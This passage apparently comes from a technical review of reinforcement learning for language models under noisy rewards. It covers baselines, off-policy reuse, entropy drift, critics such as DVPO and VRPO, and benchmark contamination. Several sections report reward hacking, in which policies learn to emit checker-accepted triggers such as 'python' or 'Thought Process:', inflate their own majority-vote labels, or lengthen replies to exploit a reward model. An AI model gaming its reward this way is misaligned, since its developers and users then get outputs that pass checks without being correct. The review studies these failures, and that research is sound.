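| 0.95 | +0.15 / −0.85 | +0.05 / −0.95 | −0.05 / −1.05 |

The same shift matters most at the extremes of difficulty. The conservative baseline slightly reinforces failures on the hardest problem, while the optimistic baseline penalises successes on the easiest. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the optimistic baseline does this whenever p exceeds 1 − δ.

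When the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, any baseline between them makes successes more likely and failures less likely. Such a baseline lies between the best reward and the second best, which is the safe range in the bandit example. If the checker is accurate, training with this baseline never reinforces a wrong answer. A low baseline can still commit the model to the first correct approach it finds, making it less likely to try others.

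Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, use a low baseline on hard problems and a high one on easy problems to try to control entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy can collapse, so that the model keeps producing nearly the same text, or explode, so that its choices become too random to learn from. When they trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, relaxing PPO's upper clipping limit prevented collapse, but entropy rose sharply early in training and accuracy later stalled.

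Wu and colleagues use the K-quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of the group average. With rewards of 0 and 1, this baseline is 0 up to a success rate of 1 − K and 1 above it, so at K = 0.4 it switches at a success rate of 0.6. If three of ten solutions succeed, the baseline is 0, so the successes gain probability and the failures have no effect. If eight succeed, the baseline is 1, so the two failures lose probability and the successes have no effect. With a tuned K, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero. Wu and colleagues report higher single-attempt accuracy on three sets of competition problems, while the share of problems solved within 16 attempts stayed about the same.

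Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that raising the baseline always increases the entropy after one update, so a baseline of 0 prevents entropy explosion on hard problems and a baseline of 1 prevents entropy collapse on easy ones. The derivation includes the push on each sampled answer but omits the opposite push that a softmax update gives to all answers in proportion to their probabilities. When both are included, the baseline's effect averages to zero over fresh samples. The benefit must therefore come from noise in small groups or from the ways real training departs from fresh sampling.

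### Learning from old samples

Generating solutions takes a lot of compute, so many training systems reuse them after the policy has changed. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest way of doing this. The method applies the ordinary policy gradient, REINFORCE, to old samples without correcting for the change in policy, and lowers the baseline to compensate.

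Suppose an old policy produced answer y with probability q(y), and its average reward was r̄. For a softmax over whole answers, the average update changes the logit of y in proportion to

q(y)(r(y) − b) − (r̄ − b)π(y),

where π(y) is the current probability. If b is below r̄, the second term holds back answers as they become likely, so the policy settles on a mixture. At b = r̄, this brake disappears, and the answer with the largest first term takes over. Above r̄, the second term changes sign and makes likely answers more likely still.

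For example, suppose the old policy gave two correct solutions, A and B, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one, C, with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. Arnal and colleagues' formula for the final policy gives the following probabilities.

| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
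| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a very low baseline, the policy keeps some probability on the wrong answer, and with a high one, it loses a correct solution. This reverses the result for fresh samples, where a low baseline narrowed the policy.

Training on fresh samples differs from training on a fixed dataset because of old failures. A wrong answer appears less often in fresh samples as its probability falls, so training gradually stops pushing that probability down, whereas in a fixed dataset the answer keeps appearing and the push continues. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that the training objective can then improve without limit as the probability of a single failure approaches zero, which eventually damages the model. Their remedy keeps successes at full weight but reduces the weight of a failure as the current policy becomes less likely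 to produce it.

Arnal and colleagues tested shifted baselines on Llama 8B and Qwen 3B, updating the policy that generated the data only every 250 training steps. Training accuracy tended to improve as the shift rose toward zero, but collapsed when the shift was zero or above. With the Llama model, all seven runs without a shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable. Their rewards were 1 and −1, so a shift of −0.1 corresponds to δ = −0.05 on the 0/1 scale used here.

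Results from an outside comparison are more mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, when both methods were trained on old samples, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but lower on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%). A baseline that stabilizes training may therefore limit progress on the hardest problems.

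*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline adds a term to the update that trains the policy to imitate every sampled response, whether or not it succeeded. When the samples come from an older policy, this term keeps the new policy close to a fixed and varied set of answers. When they come from the current policy, the term has no effect on average, but each update reinforces whatever the policy just did, which causes committal behaviour.

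*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) connects the imitation term to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. It analyses a version with an added penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With the shift, the paper's guarantee requires data that cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than every policy the method might choose. Pessimistic value iteration similarly needs data only along the best policy's path. The shift in the theorem is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so it acts as an allowance for scarce data.

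None of this applies if each old sample is weighted by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the baseline then leaves the average update unchanged even on old data. But for a long answer, this weight is a product of thousands of token ratios, and its variance is usually too high for the weighting to be practical.

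### Fresh samples that are slightly wrong

Even newly generated solutions often come from a slightly different distribution than the one the update assumes. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens but compute the gradient as if any token could have appeared. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that a constant shift in the advantages then changes entropy on average. If c is the shift, the logits drift in proportion to

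c × (sampling probabilities − policy probabilities).

A lower baseline makes c positive and pulls the policy towards the narrower sampling distribution, which lowers entropy. A higher baseline pushes the policy away from that distribution and raises entropy. These effects reverse if the sampling distribution is flatter than the policy, for example when the sampling temperature is above 1. With exact sampling, the two distributions are equal and the drift disappears.

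Training can apply such a shift unintentionally. In a group with a 1,000-token success and a 2,000-token failure, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero. But a loss that averages over tokens gives the failure twice the weight, so the average advantage per token is −0.17, as if the baseline were 0.17 too high. Since failures tend to be longer, this usually raises entropy. Wang and colleagues also find that the rise can accelerate, because a flatter policy differs more from the truncated sampler.

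Experiments support both parts of the argument. In a two-billion-parameter model, entropy changed in proportion to the shift under truncated sampling but hardly changed under exact sampling. In a nine-billion-parameter model, removing the average shift raised accuracy on unseen problems by 8.2 percentage points after ten training steps, but made no difference under exact sampling. Making four clipped updates from each batch, which is common in PPO, increased the drift sevenfold.

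Whether penalising failures raises or lowers entropy also depends on which tokens lose probability. Lowering the probability of a likely token spreads probability to others, while lowering that of an unlikely token concentrates it further. Wu and colleagues found that failures drove the early rise in entropy in their runs. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell faster as the samples got older, and that negative advantages dominated the updates. These findings are compatible if old failures contain more tokens that are already unlikely under the current policy. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the direction of the entropy change depends on a quantity measured from each batch, so neither successes nor failures have a fixed effect.

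### More actions and less reliable successes

The bandit results favour high baselines partly because there are few actions to choose from. When one of three actions loses probability, much of it may go to the best action. A language model, by contrast, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and most of them would be mistakes.

Decugis and colleagues describe how Adam, the usual optimiser, makes this worse. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so tokens that the policy never samples all move by about the same amount, however improbable they are. If negative advantages outweigh positive ones, all these tokens gain probability. A small amount of this can help a policy that has become too narrow, but too much erases useful behaviour from earlier training.

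Researchers tested the balance between learning from successes and learning from failures by multiplying the negative advantages by a constant. Unlike a shifted baseline, this treats hard and easy problems alike. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, and extra weight on failures inflated it. Across their runs, higher entropy was associated with less varied solutions, so a baseline that raises entropy may add random variation without helping the model find new approaches.

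Decugis and colleagues advise starting with equal total weight on successes and failures, and giving failures more weight only if entropy collapses. In their view, the right balance depends on how far the policy's successes can be trusted. A small model's correct solutions often follow a few fragile patterns, and reinforcing them speeds up entropy collapse. They therefore multiplied the weight of failures by 2 to 3.3 in their 7-billion-parameter runs, but by only 1.25 in their 32-billion-parameter run.

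Checker errors are another reason to distrust successes, although none of these experiments varied the checker's error rates. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 2% of the time and the checker accepts 2% of its wrong answers. About half of the rewarded solutions are wrong. With a baseline of 0, only rewarded solutions affect the policy, so about half of the weight reinforces wrong answers. With fresh samples and random errors, the average update still favours correct answers. But if the training system reuses a small stored batch for hundreds of steps, it keeps reinforcing the same few false positives.

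A high baseline on easy problems has the opposite weakness. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers would reject 14.9% of its solutions, and two thirds of those would be correct. Quantile advantage estimation with K = 0.4 would set the baseline to 1 here, so the model would learn only from penalties, most of them on correct answers. If the checker rejects correct answers for their notation, the model learns to avoid that notation, which does little harm unless the penalties also discourage the reasoning that came with it.

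## Overfitting to noisy rewards and generalisation

Researchers use "overfitting" for two different failures of training on noisy rewards. The critic can memorise chance results, such as a wrong solution that happened to pass, or the policy can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Fresh data corrects the first failure but can worsen the second, because every new batch gives the policy another chance to find the checker's error.

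A critic that memorises chance outcomes mostly adds noise to the policy's updates. Suppose a critic is trained on one attempt at a problem with success probability 0.3, and predicts that attempt's reward, 0 or 1, for the next attempt. At λ = 1, the mean squared advantage is then 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would be with an accurate critic. The average update is still correct on fresh samples, and the extra noise shrinks as the critic is trained on more attempts. Memorisation does more harm when advantages are computed for solutions the critic has already fitted. If the critic predicts every stored reward exactly, every stored solution has an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from them. PPO normally avoids this by computing a batch's advantages before it updates the critic on that batch.

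### Random errors and the J = 0 boundary

A policy cannot learn to trigger errors that strike at random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues ask whether such errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They model each problem as a bandit, in which the agent picks one option and gets its reward at once. The options are recurring ways of answering the problem, some right and some wrong. Leaving aside a factor for how the answers divide among these options, GRPO changes the success probability p at the rate

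dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, p rises towards 1 whatever the noise level. At J = 0 it has no tendency to move, and below 0 it falls towards 0.

Noise slows learning on some problems more than others. With FP = FN = 0.25, J is 0.5, and a problem with p = 0.5 improves at half its noise-free speed. A problem with p = 0.05 or 0.95 improves at only a quarter of its noise-free speed, because GRPO divides by σ, which is small at these extremes when the rewards are accurate but much larger when they are noisy.

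Rad and colleagues tested the boundary by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the pass/fail results of the unit tests at fixed rates. The table shows average accuracy on 594 other problems over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| FP | FN | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
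| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the size does not always match. At J = −0.1, the model should get worse slowly, yet it lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0. These extra false negatives would lower J further.

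At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result that the last few errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives, but that result favours the run with only false positives, which did worse. Their equation's prediction for the start of training explains the finding better. At a success probability of 0.128, σ is 0.19 with false negatives alone and 0.44 with false positives alone, so the run with only false negatives should at first learn about 2.3 times as fast as the other. With groups of eight solutions, as in the experiment, the ratio falls to about 1.25. Above a success probability of 0.5, the equation predicts that false negatives slow learning more than false positives do.

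The experiment tests the speed of learning better than its end point, because training stopped after 1,410 steps. The claim that noise doesn't change the end point also assumes no KL penalty, a common loss term that discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, and noise weakens the effect of the reward. Suppose a model fails 70% of the time at the start, and training with the penalty and a perfect checker would reduce this to 10%. Rad and colleagues' formula gives a final failure rate of about 25% for a checker with FP = FN = 0.25, however long training lasts.

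Tolerance of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. Without noise, it reached 75.9%. On a reversed question J is −1, so the update favours wrong answers. The model presumably improved because the reasoning that earned rewards on the other 60% of questions carried over. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although the average J was then 0.4, which should only slow learning.

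### Errors the policy can reproduce

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on how often it errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Their clearest evidence comes from the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The model reached 85.6% with an accurate checker, but ended at 0.6% when the checker also accepted any output containing "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it also accepted any answer opening with "Certainly". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage rose with the product of how often the model initially produced the trigger and how much the trigger raised the reward.

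This is hard to predict from the initial error rate. Suppose a model solves half of its problems, and 1% of its outputs contain a trigger that the checker always accepts. Then FP is 0.01 and J is 0.99, and random errors at that rate would hardly matter. But on every problem, outputs with the trigger receive an average reward of 1 instead of about 0.5. The updates from all problems therefore make the same few tokens more likely, whereas correct solutions differ from one problem to the next.

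Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

Unit tests also make systematic errors, since a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effects of such errors and preregistered the main analyses. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds per condition. The reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, in one condition and from about 105 newer tests per task in the other.

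Rewards during training were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. On 292 other tasks, which Zhang scored with the stricter kind of test, the model trained on the stricter rewards scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless difference.

About 15% of the rewarded programs in the first condition failed the newer tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these programs and found that 48% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty newer tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share of false positives hardly changed during training, going from 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also detected no growth in this share in 800-step runs of two other small models, although the test for growth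 would probably have missed a four-point rise in one of them.

The policy seems to have received these rewards without learning to seek them. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and a check of 16 samples per task before training predicted which tasks would leak reward (rank correlation 0.80). When right and wrong programs both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so the update does not favour the wrong ones. The wrong programs also shared no trick that could carry over from task to task. Even on the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different.

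Longer training could give worse results. In Rad and colleagues' model, the rewarded approach that is most common at the start gradually replaces the others. A wrong approach that the checker always accepts is rewarded as much as the right ones, so it can replace them if it starts out more common. Zhang also used short tasks and small models, which leave less room for elaborate exploits.

When majority-vote labels are taken from the current policy's most common answer, the policy can raise its reward simply by giving that answer more often. Gupta and Joshi report one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. DVPO's labels came from votes taken before training, so they could not drift like this, but such labels still contain the model's own mistakes. In another study in the synthesis, wrong labels drawn from a model's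 own errors lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

### What pessimism can and cannot catch

A critic is trained only on the observed reward, so it cannot distinguish a trigger that reliably produces false reward from real value. If every output containing "python" earns 1, then every quantile of the return after that word is 1, and giving extra weight to the lower tail does not change the estimate. Using several critics does not help either once they have all been trained on enough examples, because they all learn the same error.

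Cutting the upper tail of the return distribution can remove rare, random errors. If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers to an impossible problem, dropping the top tenth of the quantiles lowers the estimated value from 0.02 to 0. But the same cut also lowers the estimate to 0 for a problem that the model really solves 2% of the time, because the two return distributions are identical.

Critics may also disagree about a trigger while examples are scarce. In methods that choose actions by their estimated value, such as TD3, a penalty on disagreement can then steer the agent away from the trigger for a time. In PPO with λ = 1, the estimate serves only as a baseline, so pessimism makes each falsely rewarded solution more likely to recur. A false positive gets an advantage of 0.7 if the critic predicts 0.3, and 0.9 if a pessimistic critic predicts 0.1. When λ is below 1, an accurate critic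 can also speed up the exploit, because its prediction rises as soon as the trigger appears, which concentrates the credit on the trigger's tokens.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit-First VAPO* that clipping and KL penalties shrink an update based on a wrong verdict but cannot correct its direction. Their method, which is unrelated to the VAPO described earlier, skips updates whose verdicts look unreliable and sends some doubtful cases to a second checker. On a set of school maths problems, it applied 41% of the proposed updates. About 7.0% of those pointed the wrong way, 2.6 percentage points fewer than when the same share was chosen at random.

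### Making the reward itself conservative

A designer can also apply pessimism to the reward before training the critic on it. This changes the policy's objective, whereas a baseline changes only how the policy is optimised.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, proposed an early version for language models. The reward model predicts quantiles of the scores that people might give a response for qualities such as helpfulness, and a second network decides how much each quality counts. For training the policy, Dorka converts the distribution of scores r into

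utility = E[−e^(−λr)],

where λ sets the aversion to low scores and has nothing to do with the λ in GAE. Suppose one response always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their means are equal, but at λ = 2 their utilities are −0.37 and −0.57, so the policy learns to prefer the first. The second response is worth as much as a certain score of 0.28.

Dorka's reward model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single scores. A policy trained with the risk-averse utility produced fewer extremely bad responses. The method penalises responses that people disagree about, including some with noisy labels. It does not help if the people who supplied the scores share a bias. If they all overrate long answers, the predicted distribution for a long answer is narrow and centred on a high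 score.

A more recent method uses disagreement between models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities imply a reward, which is higher for responses that training has made more likely. Barla and colleagues split the pairs into separate subsets, train one model on each, and give each response the lowest reward implied by any of the models.

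In effect, a response needs support from every model. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Leaving aside a correction that puts the models on the same scale, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. B is now the most likely response, although neither model gives it a probability above 0.4. To sample from this mixture, the method draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability. Here it accepts half of the draws, and it needs more attempts when the models agree less.

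Barla and colleagues prove, for finitely many prompts and responses, that the method needs data covering only the policy used for comparison, while ordinary DPO needs data covering every policy it might choose. Pessimism brings the same benefit in offline reinforcement learning. The method also improved on DPO for several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Training on separate subsets makes the models' accidental errors more independent than those of critics that share their data. But if a bias runs through the whole dataset, all the models learn it, and taking the minimum does not remove it.

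### VRPO's filter inside the critic

VRPO, which Zhu presented at the ACL conference in 2026 after a first version in August 2025, leaves the reward alone and tries to keep noise out of the critic. It does so with an information bottleneck. The critic summarises the text as a set of normal distributions, draws a random number from each, and predicts the return from these draws. Its loss is

prediction error + β × KL(distributions of the draws ‖ standard normal),

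where KL measures how far the first distributions are from the second, and β sets the price of information. Any detail of the text that the critic keeps moves its distributions away from the standard normal and adds to the loss. Recognising one lucky solution takes a lot of detail and improves few predictions, so the bottleneck discourages memorisation. It offers no such protection against a simple trigger. Whether the text contains "python" takes very little information to store, and with Egashira and colleagues' faulty checker it predicts the reward well.

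VRPO also attaches a frozen language-model output layer to the critic's internal features and reads next-token predictions from them. Two further loss terms penalise the most uncertain or inaccurate of these predictions, to keep the features tied to the meaning of the text.

The most striking results come from dialogue training with a learned reward model. The starting model scored 85.87%.

| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | End |
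|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.63% | 48.10% | 36.27% | 36.17% |
| PPO | 88.17% | 81.40% | 48.07% | 40.13% |
| PPO with the filter in the reward model | 85.47% | 81.00% | 49.77% | 47.67% |
| VRPO | 88.13% | 88.07% | 83.77% | 83.80% |

VRPO avoided the collapse, and its replies stayed about the same length, while those of PPO and GRPO grew much longer as the policies exploited the reward model. But its peak was no higher than PPO's, as Zhu acknowledged in the first version, and it finished two points below the starting model. Its practical benefit was to allow more time to choose when to stop training.

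The results in maths and science are less clear. After training on majority-vote labels for questions in both subjects, Qwen3-8B averaged 38.14% on seven benchmarks with VRPO and 34.55% with PPO, compared with 34.64% before training. VRPO led λ-GRPO, a variant that adjusts for answer length, by either 0.67 or 0.19 points, because two tables in the paper give different scores for λ-GRPO. With the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, VRPO averaged 25.08% and λ-GRPO 24.08%. That lead came entirely from the 30 problems of AIME24, and VRPO averaged about a point lower than λ-GRPO on the other six benchmarks.

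Most of the ablations trained the model on the test questions, with majority votes in place of the answers. On four maths benchmarks, the average was 37.4% before training, 38.5% with the bottleneck alone, 39.3% with the language-model losses alone and 42.4% with both. Zhu concludes that each part helps on its own. But plain PPO, whose average can be calculated from another table, reached 39.5% in the same setting, which is higher than either part alone. The two parts together beat PPO by 2.9 points, and more than half of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 problems.

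### When a better critic changes only the speed

A general objection to these methods is that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so a better critic should make learning faster and steadier without changing what the policy learns. This holds when λ = 1, the samples are fresh and clipping has little effect. DVPO, VRPO and PPO would then all optimise the same corrupted reward. A better critic would help the policy reach good solutions sooner if the errors are random and J is above 0, but it could also speed up reward hacking if an error is exploitable.

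In that case the critic cannot filter noise out of the reward either. For a problem with success probability 0.95 and a checker with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, the noise raises the variance of the reward from 0.0475 to 0.18, and even the best baseline leaves all 0.18 in the advantages. A critic filters reward noise only when λ is below 1, because its predictions, which average over many solutions, then replace part of the observed reward. But the critic's errors then also bias the update.

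Such a bias may explain VRPO's results in dialogue. Suppose λ was below 1 and the bottleneck stopped the critic from representing the reward model's preference for long replies. The advantages of most tokens would then leave out much of the bonus for length. The critic would predict the reward model's scores wrongly, but this error would happen to remove something the designer never wanted to reward. At λ = 1, VRPO could only have delayed the collapse, which would also fit its decline after step 100.

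The objection is weaker for short runs, where how far the policy gets depends on speed. It is also weaker when the policy commits early or trains on old samples, because the baseline can then affect what the policy learns, as described earlier.

### What out-of-domain gains can show

Zhu and colleagues cite DVPO's higher maths scores after training on noisy science labels as evidence that it generalises under noise. A gain on an unfamiliar task shows that the model learned something useful beyond its training questions, but not that the method resisted label errors, because some models improve even when the labels carry no information.

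Gupta and Joshi describe the best-known case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that PPO-style clipping strengthens behaviours the model already has, such as reasoning in code.

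Dependence on one model family is therefore a serious weakness in this literature. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. DVPO's experiments also used one, Qwen3-8B, as the base model. Gupta and Joshi warn of contamination in Qwen2.5-Math for benchmarks that include two of DVPO's four maths benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME24. The warning may not fully apply to Qwen3-8B, which is newer, but both benchmarks are older than that model too.

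VRPO is one of the few methods with results on another model family, and they are less encouraging. Zhu trained Llama-3.1-8B on majority-vote labels, only 42% of which were correct. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 25.31% before training to 24.85% with VRPO, 23.88% with GRPO and 22.79% with PPO. VRPO's smaller drop is some evidence of robustness, but none of the three methods improved on the original model.

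A method can score higher than another under noise without being more robust to it. Suppose a new method scores 40% with noisy labels and 43% with clean ones, while PPO scores 37% and 40%. The new method is better, but noise lowers both methods' scores by three points. The main comparisons for DVPO and VRPO use only noisy labels, so they cannot show whether their critics withstand noise better or learn better in general. Telling these apart would require running each method on clean labels and at several error rates, with random and systematic errors tested separately.

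Zhang's study shows that a result from one model family may not hold for another. On held-out tasks whose original tests leaked, a Qwen model trained with stricter tests scored 1.6 points higher than one trained with the original tests. When Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model of similar size, training with stricter tests led to a score 1.4 points lower than training with the original tests.
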